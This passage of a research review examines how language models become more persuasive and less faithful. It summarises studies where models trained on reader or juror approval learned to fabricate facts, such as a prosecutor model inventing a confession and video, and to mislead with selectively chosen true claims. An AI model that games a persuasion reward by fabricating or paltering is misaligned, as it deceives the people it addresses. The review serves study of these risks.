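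A second experiment also suggests that the measurements are noisy. El and Zou repeated the training with readers described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. The untrained models should have scored about the same as before, because the writing prompt does not mention the audience. But GPT-4o flagged 5.9% of the untrained Llama's posts for disinformation, down from 7.8% in the first experiment, and 2.7% of the untrained Qwen's, up from 1.7%. After training with text feedback, Qwen's rate was 4.8% in both experiments. Its relative increase was 189% in the first and 77% in the second only because the starting rates differed.

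With these readers, the models' average gains were larger in most cases, but the harms were mixed. Misrepresentation rose by 18% on average and populism by 19%, while election disinformation did not change. So the amount of fabrication does not seem to depend in any simple way on how much approval a model gains.

### Whether the fabrications won readers over

Two results in the table weigh against the idea that readers rewarded falsehoods. Qwen's sales pitches gained almost nothing from training, although GPT-4o flagged more of them for misrepresentation. Llama's social media posts won more readers while the share with invented numbers fell. That fall, however, is not much larger than the gap between the two scores for the untrained Llama. El and Zou report a strong positive correlation between gains and harms in eight of ten cases, but each correlation uses at most three points (the untrained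 model and its two trained versions). With so few points, almost any training that raises both gains and harms will produce a strong correlation.

Most of the gain in win rate must have come from something the probes did not flag, based on a rough upper limit for the effect of what they did flag. Text feedback raised the share of Llama's pitches with misrepresentation by 0.32 percentage points. If each of these extra pitches would otherwise have won half its comparisons and now wins all of them, together they would add 0.16 points to the win rate, which rose by 5.93. The same calculation explains at most 0.7 of Llama's 4.9-point gain in elections and 1.6 of Qwen's 7.5-point gain on social media.

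This is encouraging for a developer who wants to keep the gain and remove the fabrications, because discarding the flagged messages should reduce persuasiveness only slightly. It is less encouraging if the unflagged text won through exaggeration. In one example, the description of a watch case did not specify its material. The untrained model did not mention the material either, the model trained by copying added the phrase "high-quality materials", and the model trained with text feedback described the case as soft, flexible silicone. Silicone is a fabrication that a buyer could check. El and Zou treat "high-quality materials" as a grey area, and if thousands of pitches improved through phrases like it, the probes would probably detect only part of the loss of faithfulness.

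El and Zou also tested one of the models on people. The 38 participants saw 49 pairs of product descriptions, each with one from the untrained Llama and one from the Llama trained with text feedback. They chose the trained model's description in 520 of 925 judgements, or 56.2%, close to the 55.9% among simulated readers. El and Zou calculate that chance would produce such a result less than once in 5,000 times, but they treat all 925 judgements as independent, even though the same people and pairs recur. If just a tenth of the variation in judgements was due to the pair, the 925 judgements would carry about as much information as 330 independent ones. The preference would still be unlikely to be due to chance, but the evidence would be much weaker.

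The human test measured only which pitches people preferred. It shows that a model can learn from simulated readers how to please real ones, at least in sales copy. It cannot show that people fall for misrepresentation, because at a rate of 2.6%, the trained model's 49 pitches would contain only about one case.

It remains unclear why fabrication rose. Fine-tuning a model on its own drafts might make it follow the source less closely, regardless of which drafts are used. A comparison model trained on randomly chosen drafts would have separated this effect from the effect of the readers' choices, but El and Zou did not train one.

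### Why a request for faithful text was not enough

All the writing prompts included an instruction to be accurate. The sales pitch had to stay "true to the provided description", the campaign text had to be faithful to the biography, and the social media post had to be faithful to the facts. El and Zou conclude that current safeguards are fragile.

The instruction to be truthful was part of the prompt but had no effect on the reward. When a draft with an invented number won the vote, training made that draft more likely as a response to a prompt that asked for faithful text, in effect training the model to ignore part of its instructions. A developer therefore cannot rely on a truthfulness instruction to counteract a reward based only on approval. The instruction may still have helped, since GPT-4o found no invented numbers in more than 92% of the campaign statements and posts written after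 training. But the experiment had no version without the instruction, so its effect is unknown.

El and Zou suggest that real users might penalise fabrications because they know things that simulated readers do not. That could work for a watch case, which the buyer can eventually inspect and return, but a voter may never find out that a campaign statistic was invented. However, OpenAI's fine-tuning service refused to train GPT-4o-mini on El and Zou's election material, while accepting their sales and social media tasks.

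### Property listings written from a list of facts

*AI Realtor* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tries to make copy more persuasive without training the model that writes it on audience approval. Its three-stage system gives GPT-4o the facts about a home for sale and guidance on what to emphasise. The system separates a home's *attributes*, such as price and floor area, from its *features*, which are selling points such as "bright room" or "convenient transportation".

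The grounding stage predicts which features suit a home. Wu and colleagues used language models to collect the features promoted in existing listings on the property site Zillow, group them into categories, and label which listings mentioned each one. They then trained a small neural network to predict these features from a home's attributes, using listings that had many likes relative to their views. The system keeps any feature with a predicted probability of at least one half.

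In the personalisation stage, the buyer rates each feature's importance to her from 1 to 5. Each rating adjusts the feature's score, and GPT-4o receives the ten highest-scoring features along with a statement of the buyer's preferences. Raising a rating from 1 to 5 changes the score by only 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1, so personalisation probably works mainly through the prompt's instruction to stress whatever matches the buyer's wishes.

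The marketing stage compares a home's features with those of similar homes, or of other homes in the same neighbourhood, postcode or city. It selects the features that rank in the top 30% for use in the copy, where, for example, generous storage can be described as rare for the price.

The features are less reliable than "grounding" might suggest. The network's predictions were right 69% of the time, compared with 54% for always guessing the more common answer. The network learned from estate agents' copy, so a high score for "bright" means that agents tend to call such homes bright, and agents have reasons to describe homes favourably. The local rankings have the same weakness, because they compare predicted scores. When the system described a flat as in the top 2% in Chicago for amenities, one participant called the claim "nonsense".

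### What made the listings more persuasive

About 100 Illinois residents who knew Chicago's housing market each compared ten pairs of descriptions. They saw photographs and basic facts about the home, then chose the description they preferred without knowing who or what had written it. Wu and colleagues turned the choices into ratings using Elo, the chess system in which beating strong opponents raises a score.

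Human estate agents' descriptions scored 947. Plain GPT-4o scored 1052 when given all the attributes but no advice on features. The system scored 1151 with the grounding stage alone and 1318 with all its stages. Wu and colleagues report that the full system beat the human descriptions about 70% of the time. Under the standard formula, a gap of 371 points implies a win rate of 89%, so the ratings are more reliable as a ranking than as a measure of how much better each version was.

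The choice of model explains only part of the full system's advantage. GPT-4o did better than the smaller GPT-4o-mini, but the full system also beat plain GPT-4o, the same model with less guidance. Smoother prose is not the main explanation either. When Wu and colleagues had GPT-4o polish the estate agents' descriptions, the full system still won 254 comparisons against them, lost 51 and tied 31.

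The effects of grounding and personalisation are harder to separate. The version with only the grounding stage had no information about the buyer but outscored the agents and plain GPT-4o, which suggests that choosing the right features helps. But the larger gain, from 1151 to 1318, came when personalisation and local comparisons were added, and Wu and colleagues do not claim that each stage adds a statistically significant gain. They also did not test plain GPT-4o with the buyer's preferences in its prompt. That version might have matched the full system, since knowing that a buyer wants storage and does not care about the garden would help any writer.

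Plain GPT-4o had the same list of facts, so access to the list cannot explain the gain over it. Grounding in the ordinary sense, writing from known facts, was meant to protect accuracy, while the extra persuasiveness came from choosing which facts to use. Choosing facts this way may be an easy way to make text more persuasive without fabrication, but it can also mislead with true claims if the selection hides a defect.

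### How Wu and colleagues checked accuracy

GPT-4o extracted the price, floor area and numbers of bedrooms and bathrooms from each description and compared them with the listing data. It scored the address and Zillow's "home insights", such as "lake views", more loosely. For example, an address could count as a good match if the city and state were right. Omitting an attribute did not lower a description's score. The system's descriptions scored higher than the estate agents' on the four strict items and about the same on the looser ones. Human checkers agreed with GPT-4o's ranking on the strict items but not on the looser ones.

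The agents lost points largely for vagueness, such as describing 1,828 square feet as "nearly 2,000" while also giving the exact figure. Wu and colleagues admit that whether this counts as a false claim is debatable.

The strict items are the easiest to get right because the model can copy them from its prompt, and most errors in real estate copy occur elsewhere. The system's listings included claims of "strong investment potential", "top-tier safety" and "proactive security measures", none of which the strict check covered. Plain GPT-4o advertised one house with a "close-to-an-Olympic-sized swimming pool bonus", apparently garbling the fact that a nearby park had a pool, and the participant preferred that description to a shorter one that stated the fact plainly. The prompts printed in the paper contain instructions to write persuasive, concise copy but nothing about truthfulness. The evidence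 therefore supports more persuasion at equal accuracy for a handful of basic facts, but the accuracy of the rest of the copy remains mostly unmeasured.

Two side results from Wu and colleagues bear on El and Zou's experiment. When they fine-tuned a model on human-written listings, its accuracy on the basic facts fell, and they suspect it became less likely to copy from its prompt. This supports the view that fine-tuning on marketing copy can reduce faithfulness even without reader votes. They also asked GPT-4o-mini, which simulated El and Zou's readers, to predict which description a buyer would choose. It was right only 61.6% of the time, even when given some of that buyer's earlier choices, and it favoured longer descriptions too much. El and Zou's simulated readers matched people on average, which is possible even when most individual predictions are poor.

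### Rewarding clicks and faithfulness together

In 2026 two teams at Baidu, the Chinese search company, published systems that train a model on predicted customer response while also rewarding faithful copy. In *RELATE*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) use reinforcement learning to reward adverts for the predicted rate at which people click and then become customers. They penalise factual errors and exaggerated or misleading claims, and report a 9.19% relative rise in the rate after Baidu put the system into use. They write that the system would ideally maximise conversions only among adverts that meet a minimum standard of quality, but they found this too difficult at scale. They instead combined conversions and quality into a single score, so a sufficiently attractive advert could in principle score well despite a false claim.

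*INTERACTOR* (Wei, Wu and colleagues, 2026) provides a more useful comparison. Its model writes longer advert descriptions, and the reward combines predicted clicks with a pass or fail from a second model that checks the advert against the advertiser's web page. If an advert fails, the second model also marks the unsupported phrases, and the first model revises the advert. Baidu's best previous system used the same rewards but wrote each advert in one attempt. Compared with that system, the faithfulness score rose from 0.726 to 0.872 while the predicted click rate barely changed, from 12.3% to 12.4%, which is a move straight up on the trade-off chart.

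The written criticism seems to have caused the improvement. When the writer received only a pass or fail, faithfulness was 0.706, no better than with one attempt. Baidu's checker compares the advert with the source and identifies the phrase to fix. El and Zou also used written comments, but from readers who could not see the source.

These are Baidu's own results, and the main comparison uses predicted rather than actual clicks. The faithfulness score measures what the training rewarded, so a check by independent people would be stronger evidence. About one advert in eight still failed. Baidu says the system has served more than 140,000 advertisers since late May 2026.

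An advert that is faithful to a web page can also mislead people if the page is wrong. The example search in Wei and colleagues' paper asks whether black sesame can turn white hair black. If an advertiser's page claimed that it could, an advert repeating the claim would mislead the person who clicked on it.

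## A chatbot told to argue only with true claims

El and Zou told their models to stay faithful to the source, but trained them on whatever readers preferred. An instruction to be truthful may work better when training doesn't work against it. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had a chatbot argue with people for or against conspiracy theories, with and without an instruction to use only accurate and truthful arguments. The instruction made the chatbot much worse at promoting the theories, but not detectably worse at arguing against them. Nearly all the theories were false, so the instruction came close to producing a chatbot that is persuasive mainly when it is right.

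### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

The researchers ran four experiments with 3,996 American adults. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and explained why they half believed and half doubted it. An AI model restated the theory in one sentence, and the participant rated their confidence in that sentence from 0 to 100. Only people who answered between 25 and 75 continued. The researchers then randomly assigned each participant a chatbot that argued either that the theory was true, which the researchers call "bunking", or that it was false. Participants sent four or five messages on average, then rated the sentence again.

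Choosing unsure participants leaves room for arguments on either side to change their belief, but the results may not apply to committed believers or to people who have never considered the theory. The experiments had no control group, because earlier studies had found almost no change in belief among people who chatted with an AI about something else.

Study 1 used a version of the model GPT-4o without its safeguards. The chatbot raised belief by 13.6 points when it argued for the theory and lowered belief by 12.1 points when it argued against it, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Study 2 repeated the experiment with the standard GPT-4o. In both studies, the prompt explicitly allowed the chatbot to invent evidence. In Study 3, the researchers withdrew this permission and told the standard GPT-4o to be persuasive while always arguing accurately and truthfully.

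Studies 2 and 3 therefore compare a chatbot that is allowed to lie with one that isn't. Most developers would start from something in between, a prompt that asks for persuasion and doesn't mention truth. Adding a ban on lying to such a prompt might have less effect than these studies suggest.

### How the fact-checking worked

A series of AI models checked the chatbot's claims. One extracted factual claims from its messages and ignored opinions and advice. Another picked out the claims concrete enough to check and labelled each as supporting or opposing the participant's theory. Sonar, a web-searching model from Perplexity, then scored the claims from 0 (false) to 100 (true). The first three studies produced 95,707 claims, or about 35 per conversation, of which 12 or 13 were concrete and relevant to the theory.

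The accuracy figures below are average scores for claims that supported the chatbot's assigned side. The researchers counted a claim as false if it scored below 40. Hackenburg and colleagues counted any claim that scored 50 or below as inaccurate, so the shares of false claims reported in the two papers are not directly comparable.

Sonar also rated 91% of the theories themselves false and 2% true, so arguing against a theory nearly always meant arguing for a true conclusion.

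As in the political experiments, the checker may have rated some claims more harshly than others. A web search for a claim about chemtrails (the theory that aircraft trails contain secret chemicals) returns many pages attacking the theory, which might lead the model to mark down an accurate detail. Such a bias is less likely to explain a rise in accuracy on the same side from one study to the next.

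### What the truth constraint changed

| | Study 2: may invent evidence | Study 3: truth constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 814 | 818 |
| Rise in belief when arguing for the theory | 11.9 points | 4.55 points |
| Fall in belief when arguing against it | 12.9 points | 10.98 points |
| Claim accuracy when arguing for | 67.5 | 85.6 |
| Claim accuracy when arguing against | 87.0 | 89.9 |
| False claims when arguing for | 22.8% | 5.9% |
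| False claims when arguing against | 4.5% | 4.0% |

Without the instruction to use only true claims, the chatbot was about equally persuasive arguing for or against a theory. With the instruction, arguing against a theory was more than twice as effective as arguing for one. A shortage of claims probably does not explain why the chatbot became less persuasive when promoting a theory, since the number of relevant claims per conversation hardly changed (12.6 and 12.0, averaged over both sides). The number of claims did predict persuasion well in the political experiments, however. The claims became more accurate, with false claims in a conversation promoting a theory falling from roughly three to fewer than one.

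The instruction worked, so GPT-4o must have been able to detect some of its false claims. But most developers face a harder test. Many of the falsehoods in Study 2 were presumably inventions that the prompt had invited, and a model can stop inventing when told to. An instruction does less to prevent errors that the model can't detect, which may be why about 6% of the claims supporting the theories were still false.

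### Two reasons the chatbot persuaded less

The constrained chatbot declined or argued the other side in 14.8% of the conversations where it was supposed to promote a theory, compared with about 3% in Study 2. The researchers read 60 of these conversations and found that the chatbot often started by presenting accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory. Belief in the theory fell by an average of 14.4 points in these cases.

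Even when the chatbot did argue for the theory, its persuasive effect was 64% as large as in Study 2.

Costello and colleagues attribute the overall fall in persuasion largely to the conversations in which the chatbot did not comply, but the split appears more even in their figures. If 14.8% of conversations lowered belief by 14.4 points and the average across all of them was a rise of 4.55, the other 85.2% must have raised belief by about 7.8 points. Weaker arguments alone would therefore have reduced the effect from 11.9 points to about 7.8, and refusals and reversals account for the remaining drop of about 3.3 points. A more obedient model that always argued its assigned side would avoid only that second drop, and would still mislead people noticeably.

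The 64% figure probably understates how much the constraint weakens an argument for a given theory. GPT-4o may have complied more readily when a theory had some true evidence behind it, so the remaining conversations would be about the theories that were easiest to argue for honestly. To reduce this problem in Study 3, the researchers compared only conversations in which the chatbot complied and would also have complied if asked to take the other side. Promoting the theory was still 3.1 points less effective than arguing against it, but the uncertainty range is 0.1 to 6.1 points, so this is weak evidence.

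### The cost when the conclusion is true

Studies 2 and 3 suggest that requiring a persuader to make only true claims only slightly reduces its persuasiveness when its conclusion is true. This is probably because true conclusions usually have plenty of true evidence behind them, so the persuader doesn't need to invent any.

*Just the Facts* (2026) supports part of this explanation. In that experiment, an AI that argued against conspiracy theories without using evidence or reasoned counterarguments lowered belief by only 3.8 points. None of the other variations differed credibly from the standard version, including one that told the AI to be as brief as possible and roughly halved the length of its replies. A variation that changed only the timing of the belief ratings lowered belief by 10.3 points. Debunking seems to depend on evidence, but not on an especially large amount of it. The participants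 mostly believed their theories at the start, with average ratings above 80, unlike the unsure people in the other studies.

The chatbot's accuracy on the true side owes little to the constraint. In Study 2 it was allowed to invent evidence against the theories but rarely did, and 4.5% of its claims were false. The constraint lowered that share to 4.0%. With so few falsehoods to remove, Study 3 couldn't show what happens when a persuader that relies on falsehoods to argue for a true conclusion has to give them up.

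Study 1 is a better starting point for that question. The version of GPT-4o without safeguards scored 77.2 for accuracy when it argued against the theories, and 11.8% of its claims were false. It lowered belief by 12.1 points. The constrained chatbot was nearly 13 points more accurate and had almost the same effect, lowering belief by 10.98 points. This comparison is suggestive at best because the two chatbots differed in more than their prompts, but its result points in the same direction as the main comparison.

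Costello and colleagues call the debunking effects "statistically equivalent" across the studies because tests found no significant difference, but this does not show that the effects are equal. Their published margins of error imply that the constraint reduced the debunking effect by 1.9 points, give or take about 3.1. The true reduction could be zero or 5 points, which would be more than a third of the effect. When the chatbot argued for false conclusions, the constraint reduced its effect by 7.4 points, give or take about 2.6. The evidence that the constraint reduces persuasion more for false conclusions than for true ones is therefore stronger than the evidence that it doesn't reduce persuasion for true ones.

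The researchers also recruited the samples for Studies 2 and 3 separately, so they did not randomly assign people to the constrained or unconstrained chatbot. The average age was 59 in Study 2 and 48 in Study 3, but the researchers found no reliable link between age and how far people's views moved. A difference between the samples could produce this pattern only if it affected one side much more than the other. Within Study 3, the researchers randomly assigned which side each person heard, so the gap between 4.55 and 10.98 does not depend on comparing samples.

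The researchers preregistered the designs and main analyses of three studies, meaning they publicly committed to them in advance. They did not preregister Study 3, although it kept Study 2's design and main analysis and changed only the prompt. They label all of Study 3's results exploratory. They also did not preregister the accuracy analyses, and they tested the constraint on only one model.

The choice of topic also limits how far the result generalizes. The true side almost always denied a conspiracy theory, and a model can draw on detailed published rebuttals of the well-known ones. The same constraint might reduce persuasiveness more when the evidence for a true conclusion is thin or highly technical.

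### GPT-5.2 and three other models

Study 4 tested whether newer models would promote conspiracy theories when the prompt had no truth constraint and again permitted invented evidence. The researchers randomly assigned 1,272 people to one of four models with the developers' default safety settings.

| Model | Argued for the theory when told to | Change in belief | False claims |
|---|---|---|---|
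| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | +23.2 points | 40.7% |
| Grok 4 | 94% | +20.9 points | 82.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | +16.1 points | 88.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 21% | −14.0 points | 3.6% |

GPT-5.2 argued against the theory in 62.5% of the conversations where it was supposed to promote it, and refused outright in 15.6%. People who talked with it believed the theory less afterward. The other three models promoted the theories effectively, and lowered belief by 17 to 25 points when they argued against them.

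Costello and colleagues liken GPT-5.2's behaviour to a truth constraint. The behaviour goes further in one respect, because the model usually rejected the false conclusion as well as the false claims. The experiment does not show how OpenAI achieved this, or whether GPT-5.2 was responding to the falsity of each theory or to conspiracy theories as a category. A model that rejects the whole category would be wrong about the few that are true. Only about 2% of theories in the earlier studies were rated true, too few for an experiment like this to distinguish the two explanations.

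Of the three compliant models, the most persuasive had about half the others' share of false claims. Comparing three models that differ in many ways can't establish whether lying helps, but these results don't suggest that making more false claims makes a model more persuasive.

Participants favored the true side in some ways even when the chatbot wasn't restricted to true claims. In Study 1, 16% of the people who heard arguments against a theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard arguments for one. Study 4 also asked participants to write a mock social media post before and after the conversation and say how likely they would be to share it. After debunking, the share who would post in support of the theory fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the share who would post against it rose by 22.2. After conversations promoting a theory, no model raised the share who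 would post in support of it by more than 8.8 points. People may be more careful about what they say in public than about what they privately believe, though the study measured only stated intentions.

In Study 1, participants rated the chatbots' arguments for the theories as stronger than those against them (4.11 versus 3.84 out of 5) and as containing more new information. But across the four studies pooled, counting only conversations where the model complied, participants gave debunking higher ratings.

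### Why true claims are not enough

The constrained chatbot still raised belief in theories that were nearly all false, even though about 94% of its supporting claims passed the fact-check. In the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, the chatbot still raised belief when promoting a theory, by 11.5 points in Study 2 and 5.1 in Study 3. Some of these conversations may have been about theories with more truth in them. But Costello and colleagues think that much of the effect came from misleading with true claims, which psychologists call paltering. The chatbot could dwell on suggestive facts, leave out context, or place two true statements side by side to imply a false connection.

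A chatbot can strongly mislead a listener by citing only the true findings that favour its side. Suppose ten independent studies have tested whether a food additive causes headaches, and four found evidence that it does while six found evidence that it does not. A listener starts at even odds, and each finding doubles or halves the odds that the additive is to blame. After all ten findings, the odds are 2⁴ ÷ 2⁶, or one to four, which is a probability of 20%. If the chatbot cites only the four favourable findings, the listener's odds are 16 to 1, a probability of 94%.

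A chatbot arguing the other side could mislead in the same way. If it cited only the six unfavourable findings, the listener's odds would fall to 1 to 64, a probability of about 1.5%. Its conclusion would probably be right, but the listener would be far more certain of it than the evidence justifies.

If both chatbots had to present all ten findings, the listener would end at 20% with either one. The chatbot arguing for the link would not persuade her at all, while the one arguing against it would still move her 30 points, instead of 48.5. So requiring faithfulness can make a chatbot less persuasive even when its conclusion is true, but only by removing confidence that the evidence didn't support.

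### What listeners can infer from silence

A listener can sometimes protect herself. If she knows that ten studies exist and that the chatbot would mention every favourable one, she can infer that the six it left out were unfavourable and arrive at 20% without seeing them.

The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed in 1981 that this kind of reasoning can force people to disclose everything. For example, ten sellers might have products graded from 1 to 10 and be able to prove their grades at no cost. If every seller kept quiet, buyers would assume an average grade of 5.5, so sellers with grades 6 to 10 would show their proof. Buyers would then assume that the silent sellers had an average grade of 3, so those with grades 4 and 5 would show theirs too. This continues until only the seller with grade 1 has no reason to speak, and buyers can infer the grade of anyone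 who stays silent. Economists call this unraveling, and *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) treats it as the classical result for such situations.

The result needs conditions that rarely hold when someone talks with a chatbot. The listener has to know that the speaker has the information, because otherwise silence may just mean ignorance, a point that *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) traces to Ronald Dye's work in 1985. Disclosure also has to be free, since a speaker who must pay to prove something may stay silent just to avoid the expense. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) explains that the reasoning also fails when listeners don't know how much evidence the speaker has and the speaker cannot prove they have disclosed all of it.

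In the headache example, a listener who hears four favourable findings and believes only four studies exist should rationally end at 94%. If she thinks there are six, she should assume the other two were unfavourable and end at 80%. She should end at 20% only if she knows there are ten. Someone who asks a chatbot about an unfamiliar conspiracy theory usually has no idea how many relevant facts exist.

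Limited space creates a further difficulty because a speaker who can mention only a few facts has an innocent reason to leave out the rest. *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, 2026) studied this with 414 students. A sender saw whether an urn was red or yellow, drew some lettered balls from it, and showed a few of them to a receiver, who judged how likely the urn was to be red. The more strongly the receiver believed the urn was red, the more the sender earned. Senders could choose which balls to show but could not fake any.

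The letter A appeared on 45% of the balls in the red urn and 10% of those in the yellow one. When the sender had drawn a single ball and showed an A, receivers put the chance of red at 82% on average, which is about right. When the sender had drawn 50 balls and could show one, an A was very weak evidence of red, because a sender with the yellow urn would also have at least one A more than 99% of the time. Receivers knew how many balls the sender had drawn, but they lowered their estimate only to 64%. Their guesses in this condition were about 10 points too high on average, even allowing for the senders who chose not to mislead them.

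In two of the conditions, 9% and 17% of senders avoided showing their best balls when the urn was yellow, although this cost them money.

Real listeners often do worse than the theory assumes, even in simpler situations. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) found that many people were not sceptical enough about withheld information unless they received repeated feedback. In *Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning*, receivers did not become more sceptical about an undisclosed attribute when the sender could have disclosed two attributes, although senders expected them to. Chatbot users seldom get feedback, because they may never learn what the chatbot left out.

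### Checking the whole argument

A developer could require a persuader to include the strongest evidence against its position. In the headache example, adding one of the six unfavourable findings lowers the listener's probability only from 94% to 89%, because all the findings carry equal weight. If one large trial carried as much weight as all six, including it would lower the probability to 20%. The requirement therefore works better when the case against a claim rests on one or two decisive facts than when it consists of many small ones.

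Requiring more evidence has the same limitation. When senders in Farina and colleagues' experiment had drawn ten balls, letting them show three instead of one raised the correlation between the receivers' guesses and the truth from 0.26 to 0.62, but when they had drawn 50, showing three gave no improvement. A chatbot can choose from far more than 50 facts about a famous conspiracy theory, so the listener would probably learn little from a longer list of facts the chatbot picked.

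Contrary evidence can also appear in an argument without much effect on the reader. *JANUS* (Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou, 2026) gave 12 model configurations three facts in favour of a decision and three against, then asked for a short summary to help someone decide. Each model wrote one summary as a neutral assistant and another for an institution with a goal, such as encouraging people to invest. The goal hardly affected which facts the models included. Even in the worst case, the shift was equivalent to omitting about one more adverse fact in every ten summaries.

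Presentation changed more. The chance that a favourable fact came before an unfavourable one rose by 4 to 17 percentage points, depending on the model. Models also worded the facts to suit the goal, for instance by calling a maximum cost "just $8,900". All of these summaries could satisfy a rule requiring contrary evidence. The experiment involved no readers, so it is unclear how much the wording and order would change anyone's mind. There is also less reason to leave facts out when a prompt supplies only six.

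An auditor model could test a persuasive message by asking the same persuader for a neutral account of the evidence and comparing the two. Important facts that appear only in the neutral account would count against the persuasive message. The test would not catch evidence missing from both, and a developer would still have to decide which omissions matter.

*Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) discusses another approach, truthfulness amplification, in which a skilled evaluator cross-examines the model. The evaluator might ask whether the listener would change her mind after researching the topic for a day. This approach relies on truthful answers. Cross-examination can also lead to worse judgments. In *Adversarial disclosure with cross-examination*, Fluet and Lanzi analysed court cases in which one party tries to show that the other has withheld evidence, and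 concluded that without safeguards this makes the court's decisions worse. Similarly, an evaluator that is too quick to infer concealment could reject a sound argument. Debate leaves the search for contrary evidence to an opposing persuader, which has a stronger incentive to find it.

Costello and colleagues came closest to testing the effect of contrary evidence when they corrected what the AI had told participants. After each conversation promoting a theory, the participant read a notice that the AI might have used false information, then talked with a fresh copy of GPT-4o that rebutted the false claims. In Study 2, this lowered belief by 15.4 points, leaving it 3.2 points below where it had started. One participant's confidence in the chemtrails theory rose from 49% to 99%, then fell to 10% after the correction.

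But a second chatbot made the correction, which is different from requiring the persuader itself to disclose the other side. The correction's effect may also have come partly from the notice, since people who learn that a chatbot misled them have reason to discount everything it said. And a rebuttal has fewer false claims to correct when the persuader has misled people mainly with true ones.

Warning people in advance could help with that problem because it doesn't depend on finding a false claim. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, told some participants that chatbots can follow instructions to persuade and may present information selectively. In two experiments with 3,208 Americans, the warning cut the change in political attitudes by 48%. Revealing which side the chatbot would argue made no significant further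 difference.

Halving the effect would still leave the listener in the headache example at 72%, when the evidence supports 20%. A warning may also weaken honest arguments as much as selective ones, in which case it would reduce the harm from misleading persuasion without favouring the truth. Orchinik and Rand did not test this, and they note that the results may differ for factual beliefs such as conspiracy theories.

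### Whoever writes the prompt can leave the constraint out

The truth constraint was a few lines in the system prompt, the instructions a chatbot's operator gives it before a conversation begins. A health service that wants accurate persuasion can add those lines, but someone who wants to spread a conspiracy theory can leave them out or give the chatbot permission to lie. In Study 2, GPT-4o had that permission and attempted to promote the conspiracy theory in 97% of conversations.

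Safeguards built into the model are harder for an operator to avoid, and GPT-5.2 mostly made accurate claims even when its prompt allowed it to make things up. But the other three models in Study 4 show that developers do not always include such safeguards, and Study 1 shows that people with enough access can remove them. None of the four studies trained a model to persuade, so even a well-meaning developer cannot tell from them whether a model would still obey an instruction to use only true claims after training that rewarded it for changing people's minds.

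## Reinforcement learning with a penalty for dishonest tactics

Costello and colleagues gave their truth constraint to a model not trained to persuade. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when such rules compete with a reward for changing minds. (This is a different group from Wei and colleagues at Baidu.) In the experiment, a small model prosecuted historical criminal trials before a simulated juror. When the researchers rewarded it only for changing the juror's mind, it learned to invent evidence. When they also penalized it for each forbidden tactic, it used less than half as many of those tactics as before training and still became more persuasive, though the gain was much smaller than with the first reward.

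### Prosecuting from a fixed list of evidence

The cases come from the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, and date from 1674 to 1913. Wei and colleagues used 1,121 for training and 100 for testing. The prosecutor gets a summary of the charge and a numbered list of evidence, such as what a constable found under a bed. The juror sees the summary but not the list. The prosecutor argues for three rounds of about 500 words each, and after each round the juror states a probability of guilt. A "neutral" juror starts at 0.5, while a "stubborn" one starts at 0.1 and has instructions to discount weak or merely rhetorical arguments.

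The fixed list makes fabrication measurable, much as a product description does for a sales pitch. Any named witness, object, document, date or number that is in neither the list nor the summary is made up, and an auditor model can find it by comparing two texts.

Wei and colleagues found that a language model could not reliably spot fabricated evidence when they simply asked it to, so they had the auditor list the evidence the prosecutor used, then the false claims, then any other unsupported claims. They told it to put doubtful cases in the last group. That group also includes unjustified inferences, so the count of fabrications is probably conservative.

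The auditor also checks each game for 42 persuasion tactics, 11 of them forbidden. Four of the forbidden tactics distort the facts: fabricating information, misrepresenting real evidence, making false promises, and presenting rumour as evidence. The other seven are coercive and include making threats, impersonating an authority, misstating the burden of proof, and "belief coercion" (telling the juror what probability or verdict to reach).

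A game can fall well short of faithfulness even when no one uses a forbidden tactic. The 31 permitted tactics include logical argument and expert testimony, but also time pressure and subtle cues that work below awareness, which could count as manipulation under El-Sayed and colleagues' definition. Leaving out unfavourable evidence is not forbidden, and the prosecutor is instructed to choose strategically what to reveal.

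### Rewarding only the juror's change of mind

Wei and colleagues trained the prosecutors with a form of reinforcement learning called GRPO. The model makes several attempts at the same case, and training makes the attempts that score above the group's average more likely. The reward was the juror's final belief minus the starting belief, plus a small bonus for using the right format.

Wei and colleagues trained two models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B. Before training, Qwen3-4B shifted the stubborn juror's belief by an average of 0.49, and Qwen3-8B by 0.37. After 100 training steps, both averaged 0.86. The largest possible shift is 0.9, so the juror ended up about 96% sure of guilt on average. Fabrications rose from about one per game to more than six. The number of different forbidden tactics per game rose by more than 25%. This increase is smaller partly because each tactic is counted only once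 per game.

The models fabricated more after training against the stubborn juror, the harder of the two. Nearly all games then contained at least one fabrication, compared with 73% after training against the neutral juror. The fabrication also carried over to tasks the models had not trained on, in which they played a seller describing a house and a nutritionist giving advice. Qwen3-8B's fabrications more than doubled on those tasks.

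In one case, two men were accused of stealing a sailor's bag of clothes. After the first round, the juror put the probability of guilt at 45%. The trained prosecutor's prompt had told it to be honest about what it presented, but it then produced a confession in one defendant's handwriting and a surveillance video from a pub, neither of which was on the list.

Fabrication was more rewarding because the juror was instructed that the prosecutor might hold evidence back but that any evidence it revealed was true. A juror that followed these instructions had to accept the confession. This is a reasonable model of a trusting listener who can't check anything, and the people in Hackenburg and colleagues' 2026 experiments barely noticed false claims. But no defence lawyer could object, so fabrication was probably more rewarding here than it would be against an informed opponent.

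### Tactics that went with larger shifts

To see which tactics the reward favoured, Wei and colleagues analysed 8,800 games by the two models. Some prompts gave no guidance on tactics, some gave an instruction to use only one, and some listed all 42. Some cases have stronger evidence and some prompts produce better arguments, so they removed the average effect of each case and each combination of model and prompt from the juror's final belief. They then correlated the remaining variation with the use of each tactic.

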